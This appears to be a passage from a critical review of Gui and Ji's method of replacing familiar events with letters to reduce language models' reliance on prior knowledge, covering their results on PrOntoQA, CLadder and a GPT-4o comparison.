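On PrOntoQA, more data of the same kind did little to correct the reliance on familiar events. An ordinary model trained on 90% of the data got every familiar question right but about a quarter of the swapped ones wrong. A model trained on answers alone did worse, getting 58% of the swapped questions right, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Written reasoning reduced the reliance on familiar events, as it did in CausalFlip, but replacing the events with letters reduced it much more.

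The results on CLadder were different. The letters helped when there were only 100 or 200 training examples, but ordinary training did about as well with most of the data. Swapping the events had little effect on accuracy there to begin with, so the method had less bias to remove.

With 100 training examples, accuracy on familiar PrOntoQA questions fell by 12 percentage points, and with 200 it fell by 5. Gui and Ji claim that accuracy on familiar events consistently falls by no more than 3%, which is true of the models trained on most of the data but not of these. Some of the lost accuracy may not have reflected good reasoning, since the ordinary model could answer those questions from its knowledge of cats and prime numbers.

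They also report that the small model outperformed GPT-4o after training on 100 examples. It did in most comparisons, but GPT-4o was more accurate on CLadder questions with invented words, at 72.4% with step-by-step prompting. The comparison is also uneven because only the small model received the training and the rewritten questions, and it relied on GPT-4o-mini for the rewriting.

None of these tests added an irrelevant passage to a question, so they don't measure resistance to distractors in general. The method may make some distractors harder to reject because, as Gui and Ji acknowledge, it can remove useful context. If the remark about Oliver's kiwis became "five of them were K", a model couldn't tell whether K meant "smaller", which leaves the total at 190, or "eaten", which might reduce it to 185.
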